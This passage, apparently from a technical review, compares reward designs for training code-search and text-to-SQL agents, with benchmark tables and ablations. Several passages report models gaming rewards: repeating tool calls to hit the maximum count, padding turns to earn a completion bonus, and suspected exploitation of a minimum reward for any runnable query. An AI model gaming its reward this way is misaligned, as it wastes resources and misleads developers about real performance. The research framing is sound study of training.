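Early training runs of the largest model collapsed because it often used up its turns without submitting an answer. The final training code ignores such rollouts when it updates the model, so it never directly makes them less likely. If the early runs had the same rule, it may have contributed to the collapse. Sutawika and colleagues fixed the problem with an extra reward of 1 for finishing in exactly four turns, the maximum. This is a strange choice, because a model that has found everything after two turns can earn the extra reward by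 continuing to the fourth. This wastes few turns when the limit is four, but could waste many with a limit of fifty.

RepoNavigator, the search model of Zhang and colleagues, has a single tool called `jump`, which takes a name in the code and returns its definition. Its reward is

R = 0.5 · F1 + 0.5 · (share of tool calls that succeed)

The second part rewards the search process even when the final list is wrong. The number of successful calls rose during training and the total number of calls did not fall, although a model could raise this reward by making only a few safe calls. Combining this ungated reward with the final-list reward in a single score gave better results than rewarding the final list alone, probably because a failed call rarely gives the model useful information.

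The table compares the two systems on SWE-bench Verified, with F1 scores in percent:

| Model | Tool | Files | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, before training | `jump` | 61.7 | 27.1 |
| RepoNavigator, 32B | `jump` | 67.8 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | Terminal | 49.7 | 13.3 |
| CodeScout, 4B | Terminal | 68.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | Terminal | 43.1 | 16.1 |
| CodeScout, 14B | Terminal | 68.6 | 40.3 |
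| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Terminal | 82.0 | 61.8 |

Training improved both systems substantially, and CodeScout needed far fewer parameters to reach similar scores. But its models started from a newer generation of Qwen, so the comparison does not show that a terminal is better than `jump`. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model from 2025, scored much higher than either. However, it scored almost zero until Sutawika and colleagues added a reminder to submit its answer before the last turn.

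Zhang and colleagues argue that fewer tools are better. When they trained RepoNavigator with three additional tools, its Jaccard similarity for functions fell from 24.3% to 13.7%. The largest CodeScout model also moved to fewer tools, but on its own. It used many terminal commands at first, and after about 200 training steps it used almost only two, one for searching text and one for reading selected lines.

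### Rewarding speed and precision

The software company Cognition trained search models for a different reason. In *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025) report that their coding agents often spent more than 60% of their first turn looking for relevant code. SWE-grep shortens this by making up to eight tool calls at once, over at most four turns. Its reward averages two scores, one for files and one for lines of code, each of the form

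F_β = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R), with β = 0.5

where P is precision and R is recall. A list with perfect precision and 50% recall scores 0.83, while one with 50% precision and perfect recall scores 0.56. Pan and colleagues favour precision because they found that irrelevant code harmed the main agent more than missing code, which it could usually find with a few more searches.

This reward does not depend on the number of calls, but small models still quickly learned to make the maximum number in parallel, often by repeating the same call. Pan and colleagues responded by scaling each rollout's advantage according to its average number of calls per turn.

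Chen and colleagues studied a similar adjustment in CodeGrep, a 14-billion-parameter search model. Their first version multiplied the reward by 1 / max(1, c/4), where c is the average number of calls per turn. This penalises a model for making more than four calls per turn. A later version instead multiplied the advantage by √min(c/4, 1). Over about 900 steps, the model trained with the first version moved more than three times as far from the original model as the one trained with the later version. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that an efficiency signal belongs in the advantage.

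However, the first formula reduces the reward of rollouts with many calls, while the second reduces the influence of rollouts with few calls. The comparison therefore can't show whether the improvement came from moving the adjustment or from reversing it.

In the final version, Chen and colleagues dropped the score for lines of code because the repair agent used only file names. Average precision rose from 0.59 to 0.68, while recall fell from 0.48 to 0.44. Many training files had no correct line numbers, so the line score had often been zero however well the model searched.

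### Files that must be read but not changed

CodeScout, RepoNavigator and A2Agent all take their correct locations from the reference patch. But a programmer often has to read code that the patch doesn't change. *Rivet* (2026), a paper on choosing context for coding agents, lists helper functions, call sites and configuration among the things an agent may need. It also warns that code can look relevant to a task but lack the information needed to complete it.

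In the Django issue, for example, the two methods that needed changing looked up the time zone in their own way, while their parent class used a method called `get_tzname`. Anyone repairing them would want to read that method. But if CodeScout had added it to an otherwise perfect list, its F1 for functions would have dropped from 1 to 0.8. The model can still read the method during its search, but the reward discourages it from passing on the method's location. Sutawika and colleagues acknowledge that their targets may omit such code and say that relevance is hard to label on a large scale.

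*Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) instead defines relevant files as those an agent needs to read next. Chen and colleagues apply a similar idea to training. They collected 67,074 rollouts by earlier coding agents and recorded which files the agents opened. They then removed files that a judge model classified as irrelevant, based on what the agent wrote after opening them. The remaining files that the agent had written enough about counted as correct answers, along with those from the patch.

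This captures helper files that the patch misses, but it also teaches the search model the habits of earlier agents. An agent may write at length about a file because it has misunderstood the bug. The judge removes only files it explicitly labels irrelevant, so some of these mistakes probably remain. Using the lookups of successful database agents as targets, instead of the gold query, would involve the same trade-off.

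### Better locations and better repairs

A separate search model is worthwhile only if its findings help the model that does the repair. The direct test is to give the same repair agent no locations, predicted locations, or the locations in the reference patch. Sutawika and colleagues did this with two repair agents, and *Loc2Repair* (2026) did it with three agents and two search models, using only file names. Chen and colleagues tested predicted files alone. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues that the agents resolved:

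| Repair agent | No locations | Predicted locations | Reference locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (Sutawika and colleagues) | 13.4 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B (Sutawika and colleagues) | 45.2 | 46.0 | 52.0 |
| Three agents, pooled (*Loc2Repair*) | 44.7 | 48.9 and 49.1 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-30B (Chen and colleagues) | 25.8 | 27.0 | – |

Predicted locations helped in every row, but often only a little. The gain for Qwen3-Coder-30B is four issues out of 500, and the gain in the last row is six, or 1.2 points. Published results for that row's baseline vary by about 0.7 points, so the gain could be chance. Among single agents, Qwen3-4B benefits most clearly, probably because a weak agent is worse at finding the code itself. Pan and colleagues report that on a selection of difficult issues, an agent resolved the same number with SWE-grep as without it, but in less time.

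Even with the reference locations, which show the most that better searching of this kind could achieve, the stronger agents left about half of the issues unresolved. *Beyond Localization* (2026) found a similar limit in three other repair systems on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite. The reference locations raised the number of resolved issues from 84 to 121, from 88 to 129 and from 98 to 117, but all three systems still failed on more than half.

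A more accurate search model does not always lead to more repairs, either. In *Loc2Repair*, one search model was modestly better than another at finding files, but the repair agents resolved almost the same number of issues with both. One agent gained only 2.0 points with the better search model, compared with 4.6 with the weaker one.

Other studies find a much closer link between search success and the number of issues resolved. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) compared six ways of finding code, all with the same repair procedure. The search succeeded for 54.3% to 76.5% of issues, and 26.8% to 40.4% were resolved. The six methods ranked in the same order on both measures. *IssueExec* (2026) replaced the search step of the repair system Agentless and raised its success rate on SWE-bench Lite from 32.0% to 37.7%.

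The type of repair system probably explains much of the difference. Both of these studies used Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence and writes its patches from the locations it receives. An agent that can run its own searches depends less on the supplied locations because it can recover when they are wrong. Even with Agentless, though, the benefit of better locations can be small. Zhang and colleagues supplied it with the locations RepoNavigator found. Reinforcement learning raised the Jaccard similarity of those locations from 23.0% to 26.8%, but the share of issues resolved rose only from 14.7% to 15.0%.

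An agent can fix more of the bugs that a search model locates correctly even when the search didn't help it. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) tested an agent on SWE-bench Verified without giving it any locations. The agent fixed 66.1% of the bugs for which a search model's top suggestion was right, but only 46.9% of those for which it was wrong. The suggestions can't have caused this difference, because the agent never saw them. Bugs that are easy to find are often easy to fix as well, so this comparison is a poor measure of how much search helps. Across 18 settings in the study, giving agents the locations changed which bugs they fixed but did not consistently increase the total.

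### What the second model costs

A second model takes time and hardware to train and to run. Each CodeGrep training run took about 27 hours on eight GPUs. With CodeGrep, the repair agent needed 15% fewer rounds and 19% fewer tokens for the issues it resolved. These savings appear to leave out the search model's own work, and the two averages cover slightly different sets of issues, so the net saving is uncertain. Giving Qwen3-Coder-30B CodeScout's locations reduced its input tokens by only 5.3%.

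Giving the repair agent bad locations can be worse than giving it none. When Chen and colleagues supplied locations from BM25, a standard keyword search, with a precision of 0.38, the agent resolved three fewer issues than it did with none and used 21% more tokens per resolved issue. A second method, with a precision of 0.45, made little difference, and CodeGrep, at 0.68, helped. Chen and colleagues conclude that searching does harm below some threshold of precision. Three methods are too few to locate such a threshold, and it would probably vary with the repair agent. But the results do support giving precision more weight, since CodeGrep helped even though its recall was lower than the second method's.

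A strong repair agent may do better without help from a weaker search model. *SHERLOC* (2026), a search system that also passes on a diagnosis, was tested with four repair models in SWE-Agent, a standard framework for coding agents. One model's success rate fell from 74.4% without the findings to 70.4% with them, although they raised the scores of two weaker models by 8 to 9 points. Shuffling the findings so that they no longer matched the issues lowered the success rate of all four models, and the first model's rate fell to 61.0%.

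The search model hands the repair agent a list of locations, which is easy to check but leaves out what the model learned about them, so the repair agent has to open the files again. A written summary could preserve more, but Pan and colleagues decided against one because a fast model may draw a wrong conclusion and mislead a stronger one, and because a free-form summary is harder to score during training.

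Finally, the reward for a search model trained this way doesn't depend on whether its findings led to a repair. If repairs keep failing because the list omits a helper function, the reward stays the same. In TRUST-SQL, by contrast, the search still gets some credit for a correct query. Rewarding the search model when the repair agent succeeds would give it similar feedback, but it would require running the repair agent and the repository's tests for every rollout. Avoiding those runs was one of the main reasons for training the search model separately.

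## The case for rewarding only the final result

Training an agent only on its final result is the opposite extreme from training a separate search model, because the agent's lookups are rewarded only through the answer. Many developers of text-to-SQL and search agents prefer this approach, and some of the evidence supports it.

### Why one reward might be enough

With an outcome reward, opening `staff` ten times earns nothing unless it changes the final query. An agent that explores until it runs out of steps scores zero, unlike the random policy in *SQLEnv*. The outcome reward removes the incentive to explore needlessly, although it still rewards a correct answer that the model guessed or remembered.

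The training program also needs only the correct result, not a list of the tables the model should find, so it can give full credit to valid alternatives such as the route through `order_lines`. Developers do not have to set an exploration weight either, and TRUST-SQL was very sensitive to that weight. TRUST-SQL's outcome-only version scored 60.9%, higher than three of the versions that also had a schema reward.

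Finally, rewarding only the final result lets the model find its own way of searching. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model with four search engines and no reward for retrieval. When the engine returned random passages, the model soon stopped searching. With BM25, which often missed the relevant page, it searched more and more often. With the best engine, it made a moderate number of calls and scored highest. A fixed bonus for every search would have encouraged the model that received random passages to keep searching.

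The same freedom also has drawbacks. An outcome reward doesn't discourage the exhaustive search in rollout D, and *MENTOR* found that a small model rewarded only for its final answers gradually stopped using its tools. An extra reward may or may not do better in practice.

### A retrieval reward that did not help

Jin and colleagues tested this directly on question answering. Their agents searched Wikipedia, and the training program checked whether a correct answer appeared in the retrieved text. The full reward was:

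```
correct answer, correct format:                      1
correct answer, wrong format:                        1 − λ_f
wrong answer, correct format, answer was retrieved:  λ_f + λ_r
wrong answer, correct format, answer not retrieved:  λ_f
wrong answer, wrong format:                          0
```

The format weight λ_f was 0.2 for the three-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for the seven-billion one, and the retrieval weight λ_r was 0.1. The table gives average exact match over seven datasets:

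| Model | Algorithm | Outcome only | Outcome and format | Outcome, format and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | PPO | 0.303 | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3B | GRPO | 0.312 | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7B | PPO | 0.431 | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7B | GRPO | 0.350 | 0.420 | 0.410 |

The retrieval reward lowered the score in three of the four comparisons and barely changed it in the fourth. Larger values of λ_r made the results worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that the outcome reward already teaches the model to search well, because a search that finds the right page usually leads to a correct answer. They add that the substring test may push the model away from search habits it would otherwise have learned.

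The table also qualifies the case for outcome rewards, because the format reward helped a great deal in three of the four comparisons. These models had not previously been trained to follow instructions, and a badly formatted search request never reaches the search engine. For models that already followed instructions, the same reward sometimes lowered the score. The weaker models seem to have needed help making valid calls, which is much simpler to reward than good searching.

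The experiment tested only one kind of exploration reward. The reward was failure-gated, meaning the model received it only when its answer was wrong, so a correct answer earned the same whether the model had found it or remembered it. It was also part of a single score for the whole rollout. If every rollout in a GRPO group gives a wrong answer, normalisation magnifies the small retrieval reward, and training makes every token in the rollouts that retrieved the right page more likely, including the wrong answer. Credit separation would stop the retrieval reward from reinforcing the answer, and a success gate would remove the reward from this group because every answer in it is wrong.

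The result also conflicts with DeSA's, where an equal mix of search and answer rewards did slightly better than the answer reward alone for a model of the same size. DeSA's mixed reward was ungated, but its training differed in other ways too, so the gate may not explain the conflict.

Learning from outcomes failed in another of Jin and colleagues' experiments, which trained a seven-billion-parameter model that had been specialised for reasoning and rarely searched at first. Its training with GRPO collapsed, and it averaged 0.100, compared with 0.420 for the general model. A retrieval reward would probably not have prevented the collapse, since such a reward can only reinforce searches that some rollout makes. Training the model on examples of searching first is the more obvious remedy.

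### Outcome rewards with partial credit

The best-known example supporting simple rewards in text-to-SQL is Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, a family of models from the data company Snowflake. *Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its developers deliberately avoided reward shaping because of unstable training. They rewarded little beyond a correct result and a query that runs. On BIRD's development leaderboard in August 2026, the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 70.7%, 71.4% and 72.2%. These scores are strong for models of their size, and they show that a simple reward can teach query writing. They don't show that it can teach a model to find a hidden schema, because these models are given the schema in the prompt.

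A reward can depend on the final result alone and still give partial credit. Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Think2SQL*, compare the table returned by the model's query with the correct one, using the precision and recall of its cells and the number of rows. A query that returns the right rows with one unnecessary column earns part of the reward. Their best version for small models is:

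```
query does not run:                                    0
query runs, partial score ≤ 0.1, format correct:       0.1
query runs, partial score > 0.1:                       the partial score
```

They trained Qwen3-4B with five rewards, always with the full schema in the prompt. Their accuracy measure is slightly stricter than BIRD's about duplicate rows and more lenient about column order.

| Reward | BIRD development set (%) | Average over six test sets (%) |
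|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.0 | 61.9 |
| Correct result and format | 54.5 | 64.5 |
| The reward from Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 | 56.3 | 67.7 |
| The reward from SQL-R1, a similar system | 57.0 | 66.9 |
| Partial credit and format | 55.8 | 68.5 |
| Partial credit with the 0.1 minimum | 59.6 | 68.7 |

Partial credit helped this model, though on BIRD most of the gain appeared only with the last version. For the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, Papicchio and colleagues instead chose the reward for exactly correct results. These models scored 58.8% and 61.3% with that reward normalised over the whole batch. The researchers suspect that larger models learn to exploit the minimum reward for any query that runs, but they infer this from the scores. They also seem to have trained each version only once, since the three trials behind each average repeat only the evaluation.

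Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, provide a better controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, to answer questions with a Wikipedia search tool. They changed only the reward, comparing three versions that don't score the searches themselves, and repeated each with three random seeds. The first reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The second is token F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer. The third is token F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format.

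The table shows average exact match over seven datasets, taken from the best checkpoint in the first 180 training steps:

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |
| Token F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Token F1 with a minimum | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

The untrained model scored 0.092, so training improved it a great deal with every version of the reward. But the exact-match reward came last with every seed, even though exact match is also the test metric. If the three rewards were equally good, a reward named in advance would have a 1/27 chance (about 4%) of coming last with all three seeds. The chance that any one of the three would do so is 11%, so this is suggestive evidence.

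Jayadas and colleagues propose that the groups contained too few exact matches. Early in training, just under 5% of rollouts matched exactly. If all questions were equally hard, nearly 80% of groups of five would contain no exact match, and every rollout in such a group would get the same reward. Token F1 still distinguishes between wrong answers in these groups. The researchers did not record how often groups had equal rewards, and they acknowledge that larger groups might also solve the problem. In the one exact-match run that continued to step 310, the score recovered to 0.318, so the sparse reward may be slow rather than inferior.

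The model's searches also changed, although they were not rewarded directly. In the longest run with token F1, tool calls fell from 6.6 to 3.4 per question while accuracy rose. The likely cause is the limit of 8,192 tokens, since a rollout that reached it had no answer and received no reward. With the exact-match reward, the model ended the corresponding run at 6.2 calls per question. It failed to finish 22.8% of its attempts at multi-step questions, compared with 12.7% for token F1.

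Partial credit for the answer therefore lets the model learn from groups without a success, which was one of the reasons for exploration rewards. However, it does not show whether the search caused a wrong answer. Rollouts B and C each return one row containing one wrong number, so comparing cells and rows gives both the same score, although only C's search was at fault.

### What ReToolSQL rewards

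Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, trained an agent that led BIRD's single-model leaderboard in August 2026 with 74.8%. The agent has the full schema and can run queries, inspect a column or search for stored values before it answers. The paper describes training as rewarding effective tool use, which sounds like an exploration reward. The formula is a sum of seven terms:

| Term | Largest contribution |
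|---|---|
| Correct result | 2.0 |
| Query runs | 0.5 |
| Declared tables include all gold tables | 0.5 |
| Jaccard similarity of declared and gold columns | 0.5 |
| Correct format | 0.2 |
| Result is not empty | 0.1 |
| Penalty for very long rollouts | 0 (at worst −0.1) |

No reward term scores a tool call or its output. The two schema terms use a list that the agent writes just before its final query. Because the schema is already in the prompt, the agent can write a perfect list without looking anything up, so these terms are closer to partial credit for the answer than to a reward for exploration. They are ungated, and the program combines them into a single score.

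The score does distinguish between rollouts to which an outcome reward gives the same value. If the declared lists match the earlier proposals, rollouts A to E earn 3.8, 1.8, 1.0, 3.4 and 0.4 before the length penalty, so A scores higher than D, and B higher than C.

TRUST-SQL lost accuracy with an ungated schema reward and with a mixed one, so ReToolSQL's success needs explaining. Its filter may be one reason. Before each update, the program discards the group of 16 rollouts for a question if they all receive the same execution reward. That would exclude groups where every query is wrong, which may be where the ungated reward lowered TRUST-SQL's accuracy. It would also exclude groups where every query is correct, in which a mixed reward penalises some correct queries. However, ReToolSQL also claims that the extra terms keep such groups useful, which is inconsistent with discarding them.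 It does not show what any term contributes. Kakkar and colleagues state that the exact weights of the smaller terms hardly matter, but also that they did not search over weights.

They do show that training improved the use of tools:

| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.7 | 71.7 | 2.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 70.1 | 73.7 | 3.5 |

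In one rollout shown in the paper, the trained agent got an empty result for the county "alameda", searched the stored values, found "Alameda" and corrected its query. It learned to make such checks without being rewarded for them. This is good evidence that lookups can improve without their own reward, though the starting model had 31 billion parameters and could already use the tools. The gain from training is also small, at 1.95 or 2.47 points depending on which of the paper's two scores for the untrained agent is used.

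### Finer credit from the result itself

An agent gets more information from a database than whether its final query was correct. A training program can use error messages and intermediate results to assign more of the blame to some tokens than to others, without a separate list of what the agent should have found.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SERL-SQL*, do this for an agent that writes, runs and revises queries over several turns. After a rollout, a recent copy of the model acts as a teacher. It reads each query again together with what the database returned, and the program records how much this changes the probability of each token:

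Δ = log π_teacher(token | history, database response) − log π(token | history)

If Δ is positive, the token looks better in hindsight. The program then multiplies the rollout's advantage A by a weight, which it keeps within fixed limits:

w = exp(sign(A) · Δ)

Suppose a failed rollout has an advantage of A = −0.65. A token with Δ = +0.2 gets a weight of 0.82, which makes its advantage −0.53, and a token with Δ = −0.2 gets a weight of 1.22, which makes it −0.79. The final result still determines whether tokens become more or less likely, and the hindsight weights change only the amount. These weights apply to queries and other tool calls, while the model's reasoning keeps the ordinary advantage. The influence of the weights fades during training.

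In the main ablation, hindsight raised the 14-billion-parameter agent's score on BIRD's development set from 71.9% to 75.0%. The gain was 1.9 points in another comparison in the paper. The absolute scores are harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues generate 16 attempts per question and keep the one with the highest reward. Their reward formula compares an attempt's result with the gold result. If they used the same formula to choose between attempts, the scores depend on information that no user would have.

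This method can give an exploratory query its own weight, so it does assign some credit to exploration, but the weight can't change the credit's sign. A useful lookup in rollout B would still become less likely, only more slowly. Hindsight may also be a poor way to judge lookups. A final query should look right once its result is known, but a lookup is useful because the model doesn't yet know the result, so it may look unnecessary afterwards. Most of the search for tables happens before the agent starts, when a separate module selects the relevant part of the schema. Removing that module lowers the score by 8.5 points, far more than removing hindsight does.

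*EXPO-SQL* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate reward for each clause of a query. If the result is correct, every clause receives +1.5. If the query runs but returns the wrong result, a program rebuilds it one clause at a time, in the order a database processes them, and records what each clause changes, such as whether rows disappear. A clause is at fault if its change resembles the difference between the final result and the correct one. Clauses at fault receive −0.5 and the others +0.5. If the query fails to run, the program traces the error message to its source, and clauses at fault receive −1.5 and the others −0.5.

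With this method, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 71.3% on BIRD's development set, compared with 68.5% when every clause of a query received the same reward. Halving or doubling the difference between good and bad clauses changed the score by at most 0.5 points, so the method seems far less sensitive to its weights than TRUST-SQL. Lee and colleagues report that the gain is statistically significant, but they tested this by resampling the results, which doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ.

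This method may work poorly on totals. In rollout B, the error is a missing condition in the WHERE clause. That clause filters rows, but the final result differs only in a single number, so the method may not penalize the clause and may even give it +0.5.

EXPO-SQL gives no credit for exploration, because the model receives the schema and writes its query in one step. Its approach to errors could be extended to lookups, though this has not been tested. In rollout E, the query fails because `order_total` does not exist. A program could check whether the model had ever opened `orders` and, if not, assign the fault to the search without consulting the gold query. This check would identify E's mistake but not C's, because C's query runs without an error.

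### Right results from bad queries

An outcome reward is only as good as its test. Nair and colleagues examine what happens when a faulty query still returns the correct result. They define a reward's sensitivity to a type of error e as

RES(R, e) = |E[R | query contains e] − E[R | query does not contain e]|

If queries with a particular error have the same average advantage as queries without it, training has no systematic tendency to remove the error. The error may still become rarer if it tends to occur alongside something the reward penalises.

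Their simulation contains no language model, only a policy that makes errors in joining tables and errors in conditions at adjustable rates. When join errors never affected the result, they remained at their initial rate of 20% after 2,000 steps of training with the outcome reward, while condition errors fell to 0.4%. When 30% of join errors affected the result, the outcome reward did reduce them, but more slowly than a reward that detected them directly.

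Most of the harmless-looking errors they list are inefficiencies, such as joining a table the query doesn't need, and the user still gets the right answer. Using published data on CHESS, a system that relies on prompting, they estimate that a detector flags such joins in 5.1% of queries. About 45% of the flagged queries, or 2.3% of all queries, return the correct result. Wrong queries that return the right answer by luck are more serious, such as one that ignores the region but runs on a database where every 2023 order came from the North.

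An exploration reward would catch some faulty queries that return the correct result by chance. A model that proposed only `orders` would lose an exact-match schema reward, because the gold query also uses `customers`. With credit separation, however, the lost reward affects only the exploration tokens, and the update still reinforces the faulty query in full. A query with the right tables and a wrong condition would earn both rewards. A better remedy is to run the model's query and the gold query on altered copies of the database, for example one with extra orders from the South.

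Wrong gold queries do more damage, and an exploration reward based on the same query repeats the error. A success gate doesn't help, because a correct rollout counts as a failure when the gold query is wrong. A judge model without access to the gold query might detect the problem, but it would introduce its own mistakes.

ReViSQL's developers instead corrected the data, which raised accuracy by at least 8.2 points. TRUST-SQL's schema reward added 3.6 points to its outcome-only baseline. The systems used different models and training, so the gains are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a developer with limited time should check the gold queries before designing an exploration reward.

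### Models that already explore well

The need for an exploration reward also depends on how well the model searches before training. Jian and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same four-step prompt as their own agents, with no schema and no further training. It scored 67.3% on BIRD's development set, about 12 questions behind their trained 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 68.1%.

Claude scored only two points lower when it had to find the schema, so a reward for better schema exploration would have little room to improve its score on these databases. GLM-5.1 scored 16 points lower, so a model's size alone doesn't ensure that it explores well, and even Claude might search poorly in a much larger database.

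Claude's result shows that a model can learn to explore a database without TRUST-SQL's schema reward, but not that it can do so without any training, since Claude had probably learned to use tools in its earlier training. For a developer who needs a small model that is cheaper to run, the comparison instead supports training one, because training brought a 14-billion-parameter model up to the level of a much more capable general one. Reinforcement learning also helped the smaller model more in ReToolSQL, adding 3.3 points, compared with 1.95 for the larger version.
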